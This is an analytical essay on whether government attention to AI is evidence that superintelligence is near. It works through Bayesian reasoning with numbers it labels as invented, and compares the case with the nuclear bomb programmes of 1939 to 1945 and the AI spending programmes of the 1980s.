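# Whether government attention to AI indicates how close superintelligence is

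## What counts as government attention, and how it could be evidence

Governments give artificial intelligence (AI) a great deal of attention. Presidents make speeches about it, ministries fund it, and officials examine some new models before the public can use them. Some observers take this as a sign that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans across most intellectual work, is near, because states would not go to so much trouble over something remote. Others argue that it must be a long way off, because a state that expected it within a few years would have taken over the companies building it, and no state has.

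Both inferences treat officials' behaviour as evidence about a technology. Seven cases help test this assumption, from nuclear fission in 1939 to the American order of September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". How much they can show depends a good deal on definitions, and on how often officials get excited about technologies that then fail.

### AGI and superintelligence

Officials who talk about the future of AI often mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, used this meaning in a 2025 interview. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*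 (2025) presents this as his definition of superintelligence.

Neither threshold has a fixed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a 1997 definition of AGI that requires systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports from December 2024, which the same paper cites, suggest that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a quite different test, under which AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass that test with a popular product that no scientist would call general, or fail it with a highly capable system if competition drove prices down.

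*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as outperforming large, well-coordinated groups of experts at virtually everything people do. To give a sense of scale, the paper imagines tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outdo them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Several routes might lead from AGI to superintelligence, and the paper treats how much friction lies along them as an open research question. An official who expects AGI by 2028 is therefore not necessarily predicting superintelligence by then, since that would require a further assumption about how quickly one follows the other.

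### Five kinds of attention

Government attention is what a state says, spends, organises, tests or restricts because of a technology. Talk includes speeches, briefings, strategies and names. The renaming of AI counts as talk because, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. Money means budgets, grants and state programmes, such as the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the mission as an effort to join the national laboratories, their supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one AI system for research. New offices are bodies a state sets up or enlarges to deal with the technology. Access to models means officials can examine them, often before release. Restriction is anything that stops developers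 or users from doing what they would otherwise do, such as a licence requirement or a ban.

A single document can mix several of these. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to set up a new office, a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. To give the government access to models, he also told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let it use a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order involved little money, and the budget office had to find out whether existing grant programmes had anything suitable. It deliberately avoided restriction, with a clause that rules out reading the section on frontier models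 (the most capable models of their time) as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Someone who heard only that the White House had acted on frontier models would not know that its order concerns advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, uses that test to decide which models the framework covers. A model could qualify because it is superb at breaking into computers, even if it is no better than its predecessors at chemistry or law, so the order is more direct evidence about hacking ability than about general intelligence.

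### Talk and costly action

A minister's announcement that AI will soon outthink everybody is weak evidence that the minister believes it, because one who wanted to please an investor or frighten parliament into a bigger budget could say the same thing just as easily. Actions that require money, authority or political risk are better evidence, because officials who do not believe the claim have less reason to take them.

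Political scientists studying threats of war have identified four types of costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes leaders who sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, from leaders who tie their hands with a public commitment that would embarrass them at home if they broke it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds instalment costs, which a state will have to pay in future whatever happens, and reducible costs, which it pays now and can recover by following through. CSET, a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, has applied all four types to AI. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. A public promise to test models is a way to tie hands.

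Quek tested the four types of costly signal in experiments. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception and added credibility even when they were low. If that carries over to AI, a government office with four staff deserves about as much weight as a speech. The comparison is loose, though, because Quek studied whether people believe a threat, while a forecaster wants to know what officials believe about AI.

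High spending on AI filters out insincere officials, but no amount of spending can rule out that sincere officials are wrong. It also doesn't show which belief motivated it. A treasury may put a lot of money into AI because it expects useful software and export income, with no thought of superintelligence.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation ought to move a belief. The odds form, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), is the easiest to work with. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a claim H and an observation E:

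odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works; nobody has measured the real ones. The probability that superintelligence comes within five years starts at 20%. A surge of government attention has probability 0.9 if superintelligence is coming in that time and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so a surge raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability to about 27%.

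Now suppose there is no surge. That has probability 0.1 if superintelligence is coming and 0.4 if it is not, a ratio of 0.25. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the probability to about 6%. The same sums are easier to see as a count of 100 imagined worlds:

| | Surge of attention | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within five years | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No superintelligence within five years | 48 | 32 | 80 |
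| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Of the 66 worlds with a surge, 18 get superintelligence, which is 27%. Of the 34 quiet ones, 2 do, which is 6%.

On these numbers, silence is much stronger evidence than attention, because a surge multiplies the odds by 1.5 and its absence divides them by 4. The average of 27% and 6%, weighted by how likely each situation is, must equal the initial 20%. Anyone who takes attention as a sign that superintelligence is near must therefore take silence as a sign that it is not, though the two signs can differ in strength.

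A surge in government attention raises the probability that superintelligence is close so little here because such a surge has a 0.6 probability even when superintelligence isn't close. Ordinary causes might explain why surges are so common. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, attributes the race to the difficulty states have in telling each other's military AI from civilian AI, which can cause rivalry at any level of capability. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes companies that make the transformative promise of AGI central to their pitch to investors, and officials can hardly avoid hearing that pitch. If a surge had only a 0.1 probability when superintelligence wasn't close, it would raise the probability that superintelligence is close from 20% to 69%.

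Silence counts as strong evidence because of the other figure, 0.9, which assumes that if superintelligence were five years off, governments would visibly react nine times in ten. That assumption is the one in dispute. If the figure is 0.65 instead, governments are barely more likely to react when superintelligence is coming than when it is not. A surge in attention then raises the forecast from 20% to 21%, and silence lowers it to 18%, so neither is much evidence.

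There are reasons to doubt the 0.9. In a December 2021 online discussion, *Why don't governments seem to mind*, one participant compared AGI with other large prospects that governments had neglected. The participant argued that fusion power had failed so often that nobody wanted to look stupid by believing in it, and blamed the poor state of pandemic preparedness on plain incompetence. Officials who had noticed AGI might also say nothing in public and run their programme in secret, in which case an outside forecaster would see no surge in attention.

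Different kinds of attention have different likelihood ratios. A speech about AI might have probability 0.95 if superintelligence is coming and 0.9 if it isn't, so a speech would raise a 20% forecast only to 21%. Compulsory licensing of frontier models might have probability 0.3 if superintelligence is coming and 0.1 if it isn't, so its introduction would raise the same forecast to 43%. Its absence would lower the forecast only to 16%, because on these figures most governments would not introduce licensing in either case. The argument that superintelligence is not close because governments have not nationalised AI companies has the same weakness. It assumes that a government that believed in superintelligence would very probably nationalise them, but its officials could just as well be divided, or content to let a domestic company win.

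The seven cases can't supply the real probabilities, because there are too few of them and in most of them the government paid visible attention. Technologies that arrived without officials noticing leave fewer records, so they are harder to include. The cases can still show whether a figure like 0.6 or 0.9 is remotely plausible.

### Screening off and private information

So far the forecaster has known nothing except what officials did. Real forecasters also read test results, and this can reduce the value of official attention to zero. The technical term is screening off. In the definition given by *screening off*, an entry on the website LessWrong, B screens off C from A if

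P(A given B and C) = P(A given B)

Once B is known, C adds nothing. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* gives the example of a voter who comes from either Alabama or Massachusetts. His state is good evidence of whether he voted for Barack Obama, because Obama did far better in Massachusetts. But voters who supported abortion rights backed Obama at roughly the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. Once we know that this voter supported abortion rights, his state is no further evidence of how he voted.

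If officials react only to published evidence of what AI models can do, such as benchmark scores or the length of task a model can complete, then the nearness of superintelligence affects their reaction only through that evidence. The published evidence then screens off the reaction, meaning that someone who already knows the evidence learns nothing more from the reaction about whether superintelligence is near.

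In another example with invented numbers, a striking published result has probability 0.8 if superintelligence is near and 0.4 if it is not. Officials react with probability 0.9 after a striking result and 0.2 after a dull one, whether or not superintelligence is near. A forecaster who starts at 20% and reads a striking result moves to 33%. News that the White House has reacted should leave the estimate at 33%, because the reaction depends only on the result. If the forecaster overlooks this and updates on the reaction too, as if it were separate evidence, the estimate rises to 44% because the same result has been counted twice.

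A person who follows no benchmarks can learn from government attention even when it is worthless to a specialist. If they see only the official reaction, they should move from 20% to about 28%, because the reaction means there is probably a result somewhere that is worth reacting to. Philosophers have argued over whether evidence of evidence is always evidence. Branden Fitelson produced cases in which it is not, and Roche showed in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* that it is when a screening-off condition holds.

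Even a specialist who knows the published results can learn from government attention if officials are reacting to unpublished facts about AI capability. Executive Order 14409 provides for officials to get such facts through classified tests of models' cyber abilities and early access to the models. This may add little to a forecast measured in years, because officials would be only weeks ahead of the public, the tests cover one field, and agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers. The strongest evidence would be an expensive or politically difficult action that no earlier public event explains.

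### Four views of official attention

There are four competing views of why officials pay attention to AI. The first is that they have seen capabilities the public has not, so even specialists can learn something from their attention. The second is that officials do not understand the technology, so their alarm or calm has little to do with how close superintelligence is. The third is that attention follows rivalry, lobbying and publicity, all of which can be intense whether or not superintelligence is coming. The fourth is that attention follows events that have already happened, which would make it a lagging indicator, one that changes only after the events people hoped it would warn them about.

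## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945: a state programme that did precede a breakthrough

The atomic bomb is the best example for the view that government attention foretells a breakthrough. The United States spent about $2.2 billion on a weapon that nobody had built before, and the first test succeeded in July 1945. But President Roosevelt had known of the idea for more than three years before he committed money on that scale, and for most of that time his government's interest was a poor indicator of how close the bomb was.

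### A committee and $6,000

Just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons hit them. The physicist Otto Frisch named the process fission. It released a great deal of energy and also more neutrons, which might split other nuclei. Engineers could use such a chain reaction to generate power, but it would explode if they didn't control it. Few physicists had expected this. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a history for the US Department of Energy, recalls that Ernest Rutherford had called hopes of practical atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933.

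Physicists who asked the Army and Navy for research money got none, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that the German government was probably backing research on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, did not get to discuss the letter with him until 11 October. Szilard and his colleagues thought the delay meant Roosevelt did not take the threat seriously, but Gosling attributes it to the war in Europe. Roosevelt set up a committee within days of the meeting with Sachs.

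The Uranium Committee had very little evidence to work with. Szilard told its chairman that a proper test might need 100 tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He added in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939) that nobody could yet forecast the result with any assurance. The committee's first report, in November 1939, mentioned a bomb as one possibility. The report led to a first payment of $6,000 from the Army and Navy, made in February 1940 according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the project.

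The bomb was then almost five and a half years away, and a grant of that size was no evidence that it was nearer. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments the money supported, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. Private foundations paid for most American fission research in 1939 and 1940. The committee sped up in April 1940, but the Nuclear Museum links this to news that a Berlin institute had begun a large uranium programme. The Americans were reacting to a rival and had made no discovery of their own that brought a bomb closer.

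### How little uranium a bomb needs

More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, and only 0.7% is the slightly lighter isotope uranium-235. By March 1940 physicists at Columbia University had shown that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. A bomb needed fast neutrons, however, because with slow ones the uranium would heat up and blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then in England, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls already had a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He had published it in autumn 1939 without putting any numbers in, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

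Now they put the numbers in. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so at some radius the neutrons that fission adds will balance the ones that escape. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, put this critical radius at 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius of 2.1 centimetres. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre:

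critical mass = 4/3 × π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

They rounded this to 600 grams and suggested about a kilogram for a bomb. They thought five kilograms would explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite.

The estimate of 600 grams was much too low. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, traces the error to a guess about how likely fast neutrons are to split uranium-235. Halving that likelihood doubles the distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, which doubles the critical radius and makes the critical mass eight times larger. Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis fundamentally sound.

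It was also accurate enough to change what a government could reasonably attempt. Uranium-235 is extremely hard to separate from uranium-238, because the two are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a plant with about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, ten kilograms would take 100 days and a ton would take 27 years. If a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, a country could hope to build one during the war.

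### From the British report to the first test

The British government set up a committee of six physicists, code-named MAUD, to check the argument. American officials were in touch with it from the autumn of 1940, but the finding was slow to affect their own advice. In May 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's defence-research committee. Its members thought a bomb possible, but not before 1945, and they discussed it only in connection with slow neutrons, although Frisch and Peierls had explained 14 months earlier why these would not work.

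In July 1941 Bush received a draft of the MAUD report. The British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. The president told him to find out whether the United States could build a bomb and what it would cost, but not to begin production. In November another academy committee estimated the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million.

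Much larger sums followed. In December 1941 the physicist Ernest Lawrence received $400,000 for one method of separation, and by the following summer the proposed budget for 1943 was about $84 million. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name, in August 1942. On 28 December Roosevelt approved a plan that included $500 million of itemised spending. Gosling's history shows what officials knew at each stage and when they expected a bomb. The last column of the table gives the number of years to the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

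| Date | What officials had learned | When they expected a bomb | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1939 | Uranium might sustain a chain reaction | No date | 5.7 years |
| May 1941 | A bomb was possible, though the advice covered only slow neutrons | Not before 1945 | 4.2 years |
| July 1941 | Ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with fast neutrons | In about two years | 4 years |
| March 1942 | A bomb might need less uranium than they had thought | 1944 | 3.4 years |
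| December 1942 | A reactor in Chicago had sustained a chain reaction | First half of 1945 | 2.5 years |

The American academy committee came closer to the right date than the MAUD committee, even though its physics was wrong and MAUD's was right. Heavy spending therefore followed a finding that the bomb was feasible, although the predicted date was wrong. Officials also acted before they had proof. On 1 December 1942, the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plant for plutonium, the other bomb material. Fermi's reactor in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. DuPont's managers thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

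War also made the US government more willing to spend. Roosevelt had authorised Bush's inquiry two months before Pearl Harbor, but the large sums came after the attack. Britain had the crucial estimate first but could not afford to act on it alone. It is hard to say how much the United States would have spent on the same evidence in peacetime.

Still, a forecaster who somehow learned of the commitment of December 1942 would have been right to expect a bomb within a few years, because Roosevelt's advisers had calculations that the public lacked. The spending also helped make the forecast come true by paying for the factories that produced the uranium and plutonium.

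Hardly anyone outside the project could have used this evidence. Many of its own workers did not know what they were working on until they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. To a newspaper reader in 1943, the American government appeared to have no interest in atomic bombs, although its interest was then at its most intense.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. During the war he kept urging colleagues and officials to restart nuclear research, but they refused. He then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This account comes from a 1995 review, in the New York Review of Books, of *Stalin and the Bomb* by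 the Stanford historian David Holloway.

Flerov was right. Bush had blocked further publication on uranium after he took over the research in June 1940. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes how American physicists also held back the details of their discovery of plutonium until after the war. But the papers had stopped well before the programme became serious. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history from Flerov's old institute, dates their disappearance to mid-1940, when the bomb was five years away and American research was still small. The gap in the journals looked the same in 1942, when the Army was about to take over. Flerov could tell from the gap that somebody in Washington cared about uranium, but not how much they were spending or how far they had got.

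The papers could also have disappeared because physicists had moved to other work. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had just used Peierls's published formula to calculate a critical mass of ten kilograms, and their paper did not appear until 1983. An American who looked for missing Soviet papers in the spring of 1942 could have inferred a Soviet bomb project several months before Stalin ordered one. Flerov's inference was safer because the American papers had disappeared while the United States was still at peace, although some American physicists were already working on radar.

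His letter may not have made much difference. Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report, and according to the review, the letter probably would not have been enough by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to secret reports of this kind, which overturned the earlier assumption that nobody could build a bomb in the foreseeable future.

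### Moscow and Berlin

The Soviet government had the British estimate and at first did nothing with it. According to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), a spy got the MAUD report to Moscow in October 1941, when the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was disinformation. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb in September 1942, but the project stayed small. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Beria for more support in a September 1944 letter, which the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* describes.

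In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people. The Americans tested a bomb two months later. Stalin began a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Soviet attention surged after the breakthrough, so it would have been no use as a warning.

Germany had an early start. Fission was discovered there, and a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had worked on uranium since the spring of 1940. Official interest then declined. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what money and resources he would need for a bomb. According to Holloway, Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer concluded that the scientists weren't serious. About 1,000 people seem to have worked on the German project in total.

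German scientists never produced an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235. Historians disagree about why. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew the critical mass and hid it, while others think he never worked it out. Holloway describes a possibility between the two, that Heisenberg had no great wish to build a bomb and so never made the effort. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima as a prisoner in England, he at first doubted that the bomb was atomic, and he was unclear about how much material one would need.

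Speer's indifference was a fair guide to Germany's chances of building a bomb during the war, but an observer who concluded from it that nobody could build one would have been wrong about America. The Allies overestimated the German programme, and fear of a German bomb helped to drive their own until an intelligence mission in 1944 found how little the Germans had achieved. The government attention that came before the breakthrough was therefore partly a response to this mistake.

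Britain and the United States acted on the crucial estimate in secret, the Soviet Union had it for almost a year before acting, and Germany apparently never had it. Four cases are too few to give a reliable probability, but they make it harder to believe the invented figure of 0.9 for the chance that a government visibly reacts when a breakthrough is five years away.

### AI has no critical mass

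Frisch and Peierls could estimate the mass of a bomb from a few physical constants. Even with an inaccurate value for one constant, they showed that the mass would be a matter of kilograms. Nobody can make a similar estimate for superintelligence. Researchers can predict some aspects of a model's performance from the amount of computing used to train it, but they don't know what level of performance would amount to superintelligence. Any unpublished test results that officials see would therefore be much weaker grounds for a forecast than the MAUD report was, because officials couldn't tell from them how much more progress is needed.

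Another difference is that the American state paid for the bomb, ran the project and was its only customer, whereas companies build frontier AI models, sell access to them and publish many of their test results. The public can therefore judge much of AI's progress directly, without guessing at it from the behaviour of officials.

The absence of an AI Manhattan Project is also much weaker evidence that superintelligence is far off than the absence of the original would have been for the bomb. Nobody would have built the separation plants in the 1940s without a state programme, and a German bomb was unlikely because Germany gave its bomb work low priority. AI companies will keep training larger models whether or not a government starts its own programme.

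### Whether a secret state project could be ahead

Some people believe that a secret government AI project already exists, because they think no government would leave so powerful a technology to private companies. They point out that the Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people without the public finding out, and that Harry Truman learned the details only when he became president. Skeptics usually reply that the leading AI researchers have not disappeared from public life. The congressional commission that called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project for AGI evidently knew of no existing one, although most members of Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project during the war.

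The fission programme suggests that the research in a secret project is easier to hide than the industrial work. Two physicists made the crucial estimate with a formula and some constants, and no outsider could have detected it. But the factories required new towns in Tennessee and Washington State and a great deal of uranium ore. Similarly, a small classified team could keep a better training method secret, but to turn it into a model well ahead of the companies' best, the team would probably need computing power on roughly the companies' scale.

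That would take very many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Analysts might notice a big gap between those companies' output and the needs of known data centres, though a government could make the gap harder to see by buying slowly through many intermediaries. Electricity use is harder to hide, because a large AI data centre can use as much power as a city and needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A military base could provide a cover story for the construction, but the data centre would still need a source of power.

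Staff movements are the nearest equivalent today to the missing papers Flerov noticed in 1942. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a fall in publications would mean much less now than it did then. It would mean more if dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs within a few months and none of them turned up at a competitor or a start-up.

None of these signs would reveal a state project inside an existing company. If officials took over part of a running data centre, the chips would stay in place, power use would hardly change and the researchers would go to the same office. Customers might notice a shortage of computing capacity or a delayed product, but both also happen for ordinary reasons. A separate government project far ahead of the companies therefore looks unlikely, and early access to the companies' own models would give officials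 only a brief lead over the public.

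## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1982 to 1993

In the 1980s the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain spent heavily on intelligent machines, but none came close to general AI. A forecaster who took their spending as a sign that general AI was near would have been wrong by decades. Heavy state spending on an unproven technology can still succeed, as it did with the atomic bomb.

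### What the governments hoped to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project in October 1981. The name came from the practice of grouping computers into generations by their components. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors, the third used integrated circuits, and the fourth used microprocessors. The fifth was supposed to have human-like intelligence.

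According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, the Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost the Japanese government roughly $400 million. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the programmer enters the facts that Kenji is Yuko's father and Yuko is Aiko's mother, along with a rule defining a grandfather, the computer infers that Kenji is Aiko's grandfather. Useful knowledge might require thousands of rules, and the computer might have to try many combinations to find an answer. The engineers therefore wanted parallel inference machines, whose many processors would work on different parts of a problem at once.

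The American plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), came two years later from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. DARPA wanted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and expected the first five years to cost about $600 million. It promised computers with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning" and chose three military applications to demonstrate them.

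The first of the Strategic Computing Initiative's three planned military applications was a driverless reconnaissance vehicle that would cross 50 kilometres of terrain at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoid obstacles and report what it found. The second, a "pilot's associate", would talk with a combat pilot, take over routine tasks and detect early signs of a malfunction. The third, a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group, would estimate the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses and draft orders for the one the commander chose.

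All three relied on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. DARPA estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules to navigate and would apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To see where it was going, the vehicle would also need a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, 250 to 3,300 times as many as the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional machines managed. The computer had to fit in 15 cubic feet and use less power than an electric kettle.

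Britain's Alvey programme was a joint effort by government and industry, worth about £350 million over five years. *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West* describes Alvey, Europe's ESPRIT programme and DARPA's initiative as reactions to the Japanese announcement, though this is only partly true of DARPA's initiative.

### How far Japan was the cause

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account of the American programme. DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew funding before Roland and Shiman had finished it. By then they had interviewed many of the people involved and collected internal documents.

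They trace the idea to Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement, and wanted a much larger budget from the start. Kahn thought that cuts in the mid-1970s had left university research badly underfunded, and that chip-making, computers with many processors, and AI were all ready for rapid progress. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, agrees that expert systems and speech and image understanding were showing great promise in the early 1980s. Technical results therefore did play a part, but as evidence that research money would be well spent, a much weaker claim than that human-level AI was near.

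Kahn had to persuade Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Cooper had to persuade Congress. Kahn raised the idea with Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as the Japanese were unveiling their project. Cooper didn't think the Japanese project was a major threat. He and Kahn visited Japan and came home convinced that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong technical approach.

Cooper played up the threat to members of Congress anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had gone to Japan to gather material for this argument. They were easy to convince. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, had written a book with Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to take over a technology Americans had invented, and he repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading congressional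 staff member, told Cooper that he should spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took a calmer view of the Fifth Generation project. His draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) describes it as Japan's attempt to stop copying foreign science and produce some of its own. A government might want that no matter how far away intelligent machines were.

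Kahn's drafts show how easily one justification could replace another. In September 1982 he justified the spending by competition with Japan. In the May 1983 draft the rival was the Soviet Union, and the subtitle referred to "Super Intelligent Computers", 43 years before Trump ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Cooper insisted on the military applications because he thought Congress wouldn't pay for research without them, and *Computer technology*, a review of the history in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise describes them as intended to appeal to the armed services. President Reagan was rapidly increasing the defence budget, which also helped, and he signed the funding into law in December 1983.

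This evidence suggests that Japan's announcement did more to get the Strategic Computing Initiative funded than to inspire it. The episode also shows that official alarm does not always reflect alarming private information. What Cooper and Kahn learned on their visit to Japan was reassuring, so an outsider who inferred from DARPA's alarm that its director had found something frightening there would have been wrong. Rivalry with China may have produced similar alarm more recently.

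The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, studied military uses of the new computers and broadly endorsed DARPA's choices. But two members of the study group, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks and the engineer Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. Brooks feared that able young scientists would waste their careers on problems nobody could yet solve. The board's report came out in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

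### What the programmes delivered

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the machines Japan had announced. A two-year follow-on project adapted its main programming language to run on ordinary Unix computers, which suggests that the project's special hardware had lost much of its appeal. The institute that ran the project closed in March 1995.

DARPA got more results for its money. By its own accounts, it spent almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The table compares its plan with the results Roland and Shiman report.

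| Part of the programme | What DARPA wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicle | Unmanned reconnaissance across open country | DARPA cancelled the vehicle, but related research vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University kept improving |
| Pilot's associate | A talking assistant for combat pilots | Some useful components before DARPA cancelled it |
| Battle management | Forecasts, options and orders for a carrier group | Two expert systems that helped the Navy with planning and analysis |
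| Speech and natural language | Computers that people could talk to | Results that met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| Vision | Software that could interpret a scene | No method that worked consistently |
| Expert systems | General reasoning software for many uses | Good specialised planners, but no general version |

The work produced real gains in parallel computing. DARPA backed the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, and it and similar machines did useful work outside the laboratory. They were very hard to program for most purposes, and the company behind the Connection Machine eventually stopped making hardware. But they showed that parallel computing could work, though earlier designers had failed at it, and AI chips now depend on doing huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

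Planning software did well too. A program called DART helped the US military organise its logistics. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's contribution to the 1991 Gulf War was worth everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. The claim is hard to check, but the software was certainly useful. Speech recognition moved from the laboratory into commercial products.

None of this work produced a machine with general intelligence. DARPA had assumed that better chips would make better computers possible, and that these would run better AI, which would drive the vehicle and advise the pilot. The researchers improved several of the parts but couldn't get them to work together. In expert systems, for example, they had separate techniques for chaining rules together and for reasoning under uncertainty, but never combined them in one program that worked for any subject. Success at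 speech recognition or logistics turned out to be a poor indicator of how close anyone was to general AI.

### Why the money moved elsewhere

The first big cuts to Strategic Computing came from efforts to reduce the federal deficit and had nothing to do with AI. Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in 1985, and DARPA's computing office had budget crises in 1986 and 1987. Reagan protected his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so the cuts fell more heavily on other research, including Strategic Computing.

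Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in November 1987, withdrew support from expert systems because they were making little progress. By the end of the decade it was clear that the Strategic Computing programme would not produce machine intelligence, and DARPA turned, with little publicity, to high-performance computing, which meant faster machines for scientific calculation. DARPA kept spending through the Strategic Computing budget until 1993, and Congress never demanded a proper account of what had happened to the original goal.

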